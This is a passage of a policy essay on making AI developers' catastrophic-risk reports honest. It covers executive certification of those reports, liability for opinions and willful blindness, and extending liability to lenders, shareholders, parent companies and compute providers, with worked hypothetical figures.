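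The four layers closely resemble Sarbanes-Oxley, which also relies on internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. But the accord leaves out the part of the act that puts executives at personal risk. The six leaders signed a promise about how their companies will behave, but they did not certify that any particular report is true. If one of the companies broke the promise, the Federal Trade Commission might argue that it had deceived its customers, but that case would be against the company rather than the leader who signed.

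Still, the accord could make certification easier to introduce. Section 302 works because executives can rely on a system of controls when they sign. A chief executive whose company already had the accord's internal team and outside auditor could reasonably certify that both had seen every test result.

### When a probability counts as an opinion

Sarbanes-Oxley mostly covers figures about the past, which an auditor can compare with invoices and bank statements. An estimate of a 0.1% chance of catastrophe is an opinion about the future, and American courts treat opinions differently from statements of fact.

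In the leading case, Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were legal. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still break securities law if the speaker does not really hold it or if it contains a false fact. It can also be misleading if it leaves out important facts about how the speaker reached it and so gives a reasonable investor the wrong idea of its basis.

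The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having asked a lawyer. It added that a company doesn't have to reveal every fact that weighs against its stated belief. Leaving out one junior lawyer's doubts, for example, would not necessarily mislead anyone if more senior lawyers did not share them.

The ruling interprets securities law, so a court would not have to apply it to a risk report. SB 53 is already stricter in one respect, because it also covers sincere opinions that are unreasonable. But it punishes only the company. A law that could send a person to prison would probably have to require proof of dishonesty, which would bring back the same difficulty.

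Suppose the example developer's chief executive signs a report that puts the risk at 0.1%, below the regulator's 0.2% limit. Seven staff members had forecast 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%. Their median forecast is 0.5% and the average is about 1.3%. If the possible harm is $10 trillion, the expected harm is $10 billion at the signed figure and about $126 billion at the average forecast.

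To show that the executive did not believe the 0.1% figure, a prosecutor would have to contend with the two forecasters who gave that number or a lower one. The executive could testify that those two understood the system best. An email in which the executive called the 2% forecast realistic would help the prosecutor, but a careful executive would not write one.

The case based on omission is stronger. A reader would expect a company's estimate to reflect what its own experts thought, and five of the seven thought the risk was higher. That is much more disagreement than one junior lawyer's doubts, so a civil court might well find the report misleading. If six forecasters had agreed on 0.1% and only one had said 5%, the omission would be much easier to defend. A criminal conviction would also require proof beyond reasonable doubt that the executive meant to mislead.

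The wording of the certificate changes what the prosecutor has to prove.

| What the executive signs | What makes it false | How someone could prove it |
|---|---|---|
| "I believe the risk is 0.1%." | The executive believed something else | Private messages or a confidant's testimony |
| "Our staff assessed the risk at 0.1%." | Only one of the seven forecasters gave that figure | The seven forecasts |
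| "Our staff made seven forecasts, from 0.05% to 5%. I believe the risk is 0.1%." | A forecast is missing or altered | Company records, or the forecaster whose number is missing |

The third version is best. It lets the executive disagree with the staff, which is legitimate, but the regulator sees the disagreement and can ask about it. If the executive left out the 5% forecast, the certificate would contain a false statement of fact, and at least one employee would know. The certificate should also cover the list of tests and their results, because they are the evidence behind the forecasts.

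Executives could avoid liability under any of these versions by using vague language. In 1973 the US Supreme Court ruled that an answer under oath that is literally true but misleading is not perjury. The certificate would therefore have to state risks as numbers instead of words such as "low".

### Indemnities and insurance

Companies usually pay their executives' legal bills. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, lets a company cover an officer's fines and defense costs if the officer acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to believe the conduct was unlawful. Directors' and officers' insurance typically excludes deliberate fraud, but only after a final court decision, so the insurer pays for the lawyers until then.

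An executive convicted of knowingly signing a false report would probably lose this protection, and could not transfer a prison term to the company or an insurer. But a well-funded defense lowers the chance of conviction. Lawmakers could forbid companies from reimbursing personal fines but still let them cover legal costs, so that innocent executives can defend themselves.

A company can also pay someone in advance to risk prison by signing a false report. Suppose a manager expects a 1% chance of a ten-year sentence and would accept $5 million for each year in prison. An extra $500,000 in salary would compensate for that risk. Even with a 25% chance of conviction, the price would be $12.5 million, less than 0.1% of the $20 billion gain. Threatening a hired signer with prison therefore only adds a business expense, unless the signer would refuse at any price.

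### Scapegoats and sub-certification

Companies have appointed people to take the legal blame before. The criminologist John Braithwaite interviewed drug company executives for a book published in 1984, and some told him about colleagues whose job was to be the "vice president responsible for going to jail". These colleagues accepted the risk of prosecution for a time and could then expect promotion.

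The simplest remedy is for the law to name the chief executive as the signer, as Sarbanes-Oxley does. The chief executive can stop a release, which a head of safety often can't. Britain's written statements of responsibility serve a similar purpose, because a manager cannot later claim that somebody else was responsible for a problem.

A chief executive can't personally check thousands of test results, so many public companies use *sub-certification*. Managers sign for the figures from their own departments, and the chief executive relies on their statements. At an AI developer, the head of biological testing could sign for those tests, and each forecaster for their own number. This creates a record that investigators can follow, but it also gives a chief executive accused of lying a defense, because they can point to the signed assurances. The law could reduce that problem by requiring the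 developer to send the sub-certificates to the regulator with the report, so that the chief executive could not leave out alarming forecasts and pass on only the reassuring ones.

### Deliberate ignorance

An executive who faces prison for knowingly signing a false report has a reason to know less about what is in it. They could ask their staff for a single final number and never see the individual forecasts. Scrushy's defense was essentially that he didn't know, whether or not that was true.

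American courts treat *willful blindness* as knowledge. The Supreme Court explained in 2011 that a person is willfully blind if they believe a fact is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. Both parts are hard to prove. An executive who sincerely believes the system is safe and never asks for details is careless but not willfully blind.

Section 302 suggests a better answer, because its signers certify that they have set up procedures to bring important information to them. An AI executive could similarly certify that they had read every forecast and that nobody had told staff to avoid writing forecasts down. An executive who later claimed ignorance would be admitting that the certificate was false. Companies could still discourage written forecasts informally, so the law would also need to say who must write them.

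### Defensive overstatement

A frightened signer may exaggerate the risk. Although this can prevent the company from making a release, it will rarely put the signer in prison. Accounting research provides some evidence of this effect. Gerald Lobo and Jian Zhou found in 2006 that companies reported more cautiously after executives began certifying the accounts, and recognized losses faster than gains.

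Cautious financial accounts do investors little harm, but exaggerated risk reports could be more harmful. If the example developer's true estimate is 0.1% and its chief executive signs 0.3% to be safe, the reported expected harm rises from $10 billion to $30 billion, and the regulator stops a system worth $20 billion. If every company reported at least 1%, regulators could not tell which systems were dangerous.

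The worry that executives will overstate risk to avoid prison is smaller for a chief executive who owns many shares, because they would lose a lot of money if the release were stopped. It is greater for a salaried safety officer, who gains almost nothing from a release and may still go to prison. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by protecting anyone who discloses all the forecasts and explains their own in good faith. An executive who can safely report that forecasts range from 0.05% to 5% and that their own is 0.1% has little reason to inflate their own.

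### Shareholdings and whistleblowers

Large shareholdings give founders the strongest reason to understate a risk. Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act addresses this incentive in financial reporting. If a company has to correct its accounts because of misconduct, the chief executive and chief financial officer must repay their bonuses and profits on share sales from the 12 months after the false report. A similar rule for risk reports could require signers to keep their shares for several years after a release and forfeit some of them if the report proves false. Unlike a fine on the company, this would take money directly from the person who made the decision. It would have less effect on a founder who wants power more than money.

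All of these rules depend on someone reporting a missing forecast or a pressured employee to the authorities. SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers, but it doesn't pay them. American securities law gives whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties in successful cases, if the penalties exceed $1 million. The maximum SB 53 fine for one violation doesn't exceed that threshold, so a whistleblower would receive nothing under the same rule. An engineer who risks a career at one of the few leading AI companies might need a reward based on the size of the deception, or at least a guaranteed payment of several years' salary.

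## Liability for investors, parent companies and compute providers

Chief executives can go to prison for signing a false risk report, but they don't have enough money to cover the damage from a catastrophe. The companies that own, finance or supply an AI developer often have more money than it does, and some have access to its internal information. Extended liability would make one of these companies pay for harm that the developer caused.

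### When extended liability works

Employers usually have to pay for accidents their employees cause at work. Employers have more money than their employees and can train or dismiss them.

Shavell explains why both facts matter. Putting the added party's assets at risk along with the injurer's gives the pair a better reason to avoid activities that aren't worth the danger. If the added party can also observe how careful the injurer is, it will insist on better precautions. A general contractor can visit a building site and dismiss a reckless subcontractor, but a bank that never sees the site can only charge more for its loan. If the added party cannot observe the injurer's care, it may be better to make it liable for only part of the harm.

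Making another party liable can lead to honest risk reports only if that party can find out what the developer believes. A bank might notice that a developer had halved its safety team without learning that the remaining staff estimated the risk at 1%.

Suppose a partner with $500 billion of its own shared the example developer's liability. If the partner knew that the true risk was 1%, it would expect to lose $5 billion and would charge the developer at least that much. Lying would then earn the developer $10 billion instead of $15 billion. It would stop being profitable at a 2% risk instead of 4%, the same threshold as if the developer itself held $1 trillion. If the partner knew only the reported risk, say 0.1%, it would charge $500 million whatever the true risk was, and lying would be profitable until the true risk reached 3.9%.

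### Lenders

*How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford, 1995) showed that making lenders liable can cause more accidents. The lender in the model cannot see how careful the borrower is, so it protects itself by asking for a larger repayment, which the borrower makes only if there is no accident. The borrower then keeps less when there is no accident, so it has less to lose if one happens.

*Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) illustrates this effect with a numerical example. A taxi owner borrows $300 to buy a medallion, the license to run a cab in New York, and the cab will earn another $200. Taking care requires effort that the owner values at $18, and it cuts the chance of a $1,000 accident from 20% to 10%. Care reduces expected harm by $100, so it is worthwhile for society. The table shows whether it is also worthwhile for the owner, depending on who collects first after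 an accident.

| Rule | Repayment the lender asks for | What the owner loses in an accident | What care saves the owner | Is care worth $18 to the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender collects before victims | $300 | $200 | $20 | Yes |
| Victims collect before the lender | $333 | $167 | $16.70 | No |
| The lender also pays whatever victims are still owed | $389 | $111 | $11.10 | No |

In the last row, an accident would cost the lender its $300 loan and another $500 in damages. If the chance of an accident were 10%, the lender would break even with a repayment of $389. But it can work out that an owner who owes that much will be careless, which doubles the chance of an accident. The lender would then need $500 to break even, which is everything the business has.

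In Pitchford's model, the best rule makes the lender liable for only part of the harm, or requires the owners to put up a minimum amount of their own money. Other economists objected that real lenders have more ways to influence a borrower than his model allowed. Pitchford (2001), in a reply also titled *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, accepted that the perverse effect is smaller when the lender is wealthy and has strong bargaining power. Banks that lend to a developer as sought-after as Anthropic are probably wealthy enough, but they may lack the bargaining power.

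A borrower can also use debt to become judgment-proof. The taxi owner could borrow another $200 against the cab's future earnings and spend it, so that an accident would cost the owner nothing. The example developer could likewise borrow $400 billion against its data centers and pay the money to its shareholders. Victims could then collect only $100 billion, and lying would be profitable at any risk up to 20%.

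Lawmakers could discourage this by letting victims collect before lenders. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried expected such a rule to make lenders watch borrowers more closely. Che and Spier reply that the rule also raises the interest rate, which weakens the owner's reason to take care, as in the second row of the table. They instead propose a "Limited Seniority Rule", under which lenders would collect first up to a fixed limit and rank behind victims for anything above it. With a $300 limit, the taxi owner borrows exactly $300 and takes care.

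For an AI developer, the limit could be the price of the chips and buildings bought with the loan. Lenders could then finance computing power at low interest rates, but a developer could not use debt to strip out its other assets. The rule would not help victims when a developer rents its chips, because they cannot seize rented chips.

American law has tried making lenders liable for their borrowers' pollution. In 1990 a federal appeals court suggested that a lender to a bankrupt cloth-printing company could owe cleanup costs if it had merely been able to influence how the company handled its waste. Banks objected, and in 1996 Congress limited this liability to lenders that take part in managing the polluted site. A lender is now safest if it asks few questions about waste, whereas a regulator would want a lender to an AI developer to ask many questions about risk.

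A liable bank may also rescue the borrower. *Environmental Risks*, a study of banks' liability for pollution, finds that liable banks are more willing to refinance a company after an accident. The prospect of refinancing could weaken the owners' incentives in the same way as a government rescue. This would not apply to the worst AI disasters, which would leave a developer too deep in debt to refinance.

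### Shareholders

In 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed ending limited liability for harm to strangers. Shareholders would owe whatever the company could not pay, in proportion to their shareholdings. Somebody with 1% of the shares would owe 1% of the shortfall, regardless of the other shareholders' wealth.

After a $10 trillion catastrophe, the example developer would pay $500 billion and its shareholders would owe $9.5 trillion. If the shares had been worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic's were at its offering price, an investor with $10,000 of shares would owe about $63,000. A founder with 10% would owe $950 billion, more than any person has. The rule works better for smaller disasters. If the harm were $520 billion, the small investor would owe $133, and most shareholders could pay their part.

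One objection to holding shareholders liable is the cost of collecting from millions of people, many of them abroad. Hansmann and Kraakman thought that courts could manage this much as tax authorities do, and their view has some historical support. From the 1860s to the 1930s, if an American national bank failed, its shareholders could owe up to the face value of their shares on top of their investment. Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller found that receivers collected roughly half of what they demanded. Richard Grossman found that banks took fewer risks in states with similar rules in normal times, but not during widespread crises.

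If the example developer's shareholders owed another $500 billion and receivers collected half, $750 billion would be at stake. Lying would then become unprofitable once the risk reached 2.7%, instead of 4%.

Investors could also avoid the liability by selling their shares to people who cannot pay. Joseph Grundfest argued in 1992 that shares would end up with holders whom courts could not reach, while richer investors kept a claim on the profits through other contracts. To prevent this kind of evasion, Hansmann and Kraakman proposed holding liable whoever owned the shares when managers learned that large claims were likely. That rule suits a drug whose side effects emerge over years, but a developer that privately estimates a 1% risk of catastrophe does not think claims are likely. The liability would therefore attach only when the catastrophe happened, and by then the shares might already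 belong to people who cannot pay.

Investor liability would also reach index funds, which have to hold nearly every large company and cannot sell a company's shares just because the company looks dangerous. The funds' savers would owe the money without having any say in the company's decisions. A fund invested across the whole economy has a reason to prefer caution, because a $10 trillion catastrophe would damage its other holdings too, but it seldom has staff who could judge a risk report.

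Shareholder liability could even make reports less honest. If shareholders expected to pay in full, a published 1% risk would reduce the developer's market value by about $95 billion, their share of the expected harm. Managers who own shares would gain by publishing 0.1% instead. Investors would have to find out the true risk themselves before the share price could discipline the developer.

### Parent companies

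A parent company is usually liable only as a shareholder, so it can lose no more than it invested in a subsidiary. A court can hold the parent liable for the subsidiary's debts, which is called piercing the corporate veil, but normally only if the parent used the subsidiary to deceive people or treated the subsidiary's money as its own. Che and Spier cite a 1966 case about a New York taxi business that had divided its cabs among separate corporations. The court refused to pierce the veil when the only reason was that each corporation had too little money.

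The leading case on parent companies and pollution is *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). The federal government wanted CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, to help pay for cleaning up a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan, whose operator had been a CPC subsidiary for several years. The cleanup was expected to cost tens of millions of dollars. The Supreme Court ruled that a parent that owns and controls a subsidiary owes cleanup costs only if a court pierces the corporate veil or if the parent itself ran the plant, especially the operations that dealt with pollution.

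The economists Pat Akey and Ian Appel used this ruling to measure the effect of parent liability. The ruling had more effect in parts of the country where courts had previously been readier to hold parents responsible. In a 2021 paper, they found that subsidiaries whose parents gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic pollution. The plants did not seem to be producing more, so the increase appeared to come from lower spending on pollution controls.

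That is good evidence that a parent's liability affects what its subsidiary does. The change was modest, though, and the parents could have afforded most of these cleanups. A parent facing $10 trillion in claims would also be judgment-proof.

Large companies can also hand dangerous work to independent firms, as Allied Chemical did with Kepone. Che and Spier report Ringleb and Wiggins's estimate that this practice increased the number of small American corporations by 20% between 1967 and 1980. Oil companies, however, brought more work in-house after their liability for spills rose, according to a study by Richard Brooks that Che and Spier (2005) describe in an earlier draft of *Strategic Judgment Proofing*. Brooks thought the companies might have needed closer control to meet the higher standard of care.

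Either response is possible in AI. A rich company could train its riskiest models in a subsidiary with little money, and making parents liable would remove the advantage of doing so. The company could then pay an independent start-up to do the training. But it would lose control of a very valuable model, which is a stronger deterrent than a pesticide maker would face.

### The owners and investors behind AI developers

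The leading developers have very different owners. The table gives the main links and the last widely reported stakes, which later share sales have probably reduced.

| Company | Link to a developer | Money beyond the developer's own | Influence over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Runs Google DeepMind in-house | Victims could already sue Google | Full |
| SpaceX | Owns xAI | Its rocket and satellite businesses | Full |
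| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints OpenAI's board; held about 26% in October 2025 | Little, because most of its wealth is OpenAI shares | Full, through the board |
| Microsoft | Held about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025 | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Limited |
| Google | Held about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025 | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Very limited, with no votes or board seats |
| Amazon | Had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024 | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Limited, though it is also a major supplier |
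| Nvidia | Has invested in several developers | Large | Limited, though it sells them chips |

At OpenAI, money and control belong to different organizations. The foundation could stop a release, but a catastrophe that ruined OpenAI would also wipe out most of the foundation's wealth. Microsoft could pay a large judgment, but it gave up its non-voting seat on OpenAI's board in 2024. Extended liability would be simplest to apply to SpaceX, which has both the money and control over xAI. If xAI is a separate legal entity, victims would have to pierce the corporate veil or show that SpaceX itself made the dangerous decisions.

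Some investors know more about a developer than an ordinary shareholder would. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff reported that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, gave the large companies varying rights to be consulted and could give them access to sensitive technical and business information. An investor with that access might learn that a developer's internal risk estimate was higher than its published one.

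An investor could afford a fine large enough to deter it from keeping quiet about a developer's lie, because it gains only its share of the profit. If an investor owned 27% of the example developer, its share of a $20 billion gain from lying would be $5.4 billion. With a 25% chance of detection, a fine of about $22 billion would make keeping quiet unprofitable, and Microsoft could pay that.

American securities law applies a similar principle to share sales. Banks that sell a company's new shares to the public can be liable for false statements in its registration filing unless they made a reasonable investigation. A law on risk reports could likewise excuse a large investor that had examined the developer's tests and forecasts and told the regulator about any discrepancy. The law would have to cover every investor above a certain size, because otherwise investors would give up their right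 to see the information to avoid liability, as lenders to polluting companies have reason to do.

Investors with stakes in several rivals might also slow the race between them. An investor that owned a tenth of each of two competing developers would gain nothing if one took customers from the other, but would owe money if either caused a disaster, so it would want both to be careful. However, it might also persuade them to raise prices, and competition authorities are already wary of these overlapping stakes.

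### Compute providers

Developers rent much of their computing power from a few large companies. These providers can see how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much data moves between the chips, which is often enough to recognize a large training run. Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that cloud companies could help regulators by keeping records of such runs, checking customers' claims about them and cutting off customers that break the rules.

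A compute provider normally cannot see what a developer's staff think of a model, or read test results that the developer has encrypted. It could confirm how much computing power the developer used on a given date, but not whether the developer believed its own risk estimate of, say, 0.1%.

A provider would also be reluctant to cut off one of its best customers. Suppose a cloud company sells the example developer $40 billion of computing a year, keeps $12 billion as profit, and could lose $500 billion of its own in a catastrophe. Refusing to serve the developer for a year would make financial sense only if the risk of catastrophe that year were above 2.4%. If the provider believed the developer's reported risk of 0.1%, it would expect to lose just $500 million and would continue. Anthropic's computing commitments of more than $450 billion by 2030 suggest that suppliers depend heavily on these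 contracts, especially suppliers that have borrowed to build for one customer.

Current American law gives victims little recourse against a provider that only rents out computers. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Twitter, Google and Facebook had not aided a terrorist attack merely by offering generally available services that the group behind it used. A cloud company that knew a particular customer was hiding a dangerous test result would have a weaker defense.

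California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required anyone running a large computing cluster, including cloud companies, to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' use of the cluster. The bill would not have required operators to judge how dangerous a model was.

Full liability would require compute providers to judge how dangerous their customers are, and it could have unwelcome side effects. Google, Microsoft and Amazon build AI models themselves, so a right to inspect their customers' tests would let them examine their competitors' work. A provider that could not tell safe customers from dangerous ones would raise prices for all of them. Developers could also move to providers with less money. The economists James Boyd and Daniel Ingberman warned in the 1990s that companies liable for harm caused by others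 may reduce their own capital to escape that liability. Cloud companies could do this easily by putting data centers into separate, heavily indebted companies, a structure that the financiers of Anthropic's leased chips already use for ordinary business reasons.

Capping liability would reduce some of these problems. A cap also largely solves a similar weakness in Friedman's proposal to make rival developers pay for harm the others cause. A provider that owed at most $10 billion would still have a reason to ask for an outside audit before a large training run, and it would gain little by restructuring its whole business to avoid the liability.

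### How contracts can undo a split

Companies that work together can often undo a government's division of a penalty between them. Suppose a regulator has a 25% chance of detecting a false report and splits the $80 billion fine equally between the example developer and its cloud provider. If the developer lies, the provider expects to pay $10 billion. If the provider can recognize the lie, it raises its price by that amount. The lie then costs the developer $20 billion on average, the same as if it owed the whole fine.

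Economists call this the equivalence principle. *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers* (Pommey, 2026) traces it to two papers from the early 1990s and proves a version about a company owner who hires a worker to prevent accidents. As long as the owner makes sure the worker can always pay, only the total fine affects how careful the worker is.

The principle fails if the worker might not be able to pay. Neither the owner nor the worker loses anything from the part of the fine that the worker cannot pay, so they behave as though the fine were smaller. Pommey finds that a regulator that wants as few accidents as possible should then impose the whole fine on the owner. The owner cannot take more from the worker than the worker has, but it can promise a larger bonus if there is no accident.

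A rich parent company with a poor AI subsidiary is in much the same position. If the subsidiary had only $60 billion left, no fine on it could deter a lie about risk, but an $80 billion fine on the parent would still cancel the gain from lying. The parent also chooses the subsidiary's managers, so it can reward them for accurate reports.

Pommey also studies two partners who might both run out of money. They agree that after an accident, the profits will go to whichever partner the regulator fines less. The regulator does best by splitting the fine almost equally, with somewhat more on the partner who is likely to be richer. A developer and a large investor are more like these partners than like an owner and a worker.

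Splitting the fine weakens deterrence if the added party cannot recognize a lie. A cloud provider would then charge honest and dishonest developers the same price, so lying would cost the developer only its own half of the fine, or $10 billion on average. Fining the developer the full $80 billion would deter it more, even if it could pay only $60 billion.

### What the 2026 bills would reach

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model law on strict liability, would make parent companies and affiliates liable only in some cases. A company counts as a developer if it controls another developer "through day-to-day managerial authority" over how that developer builds, tests or releases models. Passive investors, lenders and individual board members are exempt. So are cloud companies, unless they direct or materially shape a model's development.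 SpaceX would probably be liable for an xAI model if SpaceX executives run xAI's releases. Microsoft would probably not be liable for OpenAI's models.

The test is clear, but like *Bestfoods*, it gives parent companies a reason to stay out of their subsidiaries' decisions. A parent could avoid liability by leaving every safety decision to its subsidiary's managers, even though it might be the only company with both the money and the authority to stop a release.

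The model law extends liability further among developers. If one company builds on another's model, both can be liable for the whole harm, and whichever pays can seek a contribution from the other. A company that publishes a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes involving any version of it for five years. If a start-up with almost no assets adapted a trillion-dollar company's model, victims could sue the larger company. That company would have a strong reason to estimate the risk accurately before publishing the weights, since it could not inspect every later user.

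The model law also voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to cover a developer's liability under the law. This stops developers from passing the cost to small customers. Read literally, though, the provision would also void a developer's liability insurance and any guarantee from a rich investor, both of which help victims. The drafters presumably did not intend that, and an exception for insurers and voluntary guarantors would fix it.

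A companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), may go further. It would treat frontier models as products, and its stated purposes include "joint and several liability across the AI value chain". Under joint and several liability, victims can collect the whole sum from any one of the companies responsible. The value chain could include suppliers and businesses that use the models, as well as developers.

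Neither model law is mainly about false reports. The laws that require reports mostly use affiliates to decide who must file. California's SB 53, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, defines an affiliate as any person who controls a developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. Only the developer can be fined for a false report.

The FRONTIER bill from the U.S. House of Representatives takes the same approach to false reports. It would also make a privately held large developer name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, which could help a regulator find investors with inside knowledge. For a publicly traded developer the threshold rises to 50%, so Anthropic, which went public in November, might have nobody to name. However, securities law already requires most holders of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to identify themselves.

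The bill's emergency orders would bind many more companies. If the Secretary of Commerce suspended a model, the order would apply to the developer's affiliates and to anyone else who knew about the order and helped the developer defy it. That could include a cloud company that kept running the model. The cloud company would only have to switch the model off, without estimating the risk or knowing what the developer believed. The maximum fine of $10 million a day is less than the roughly $33 million a day that the hypothetical cloud provider earns from the example developer, so the threat of prison for willful violations would have to provide most of the deterrence.
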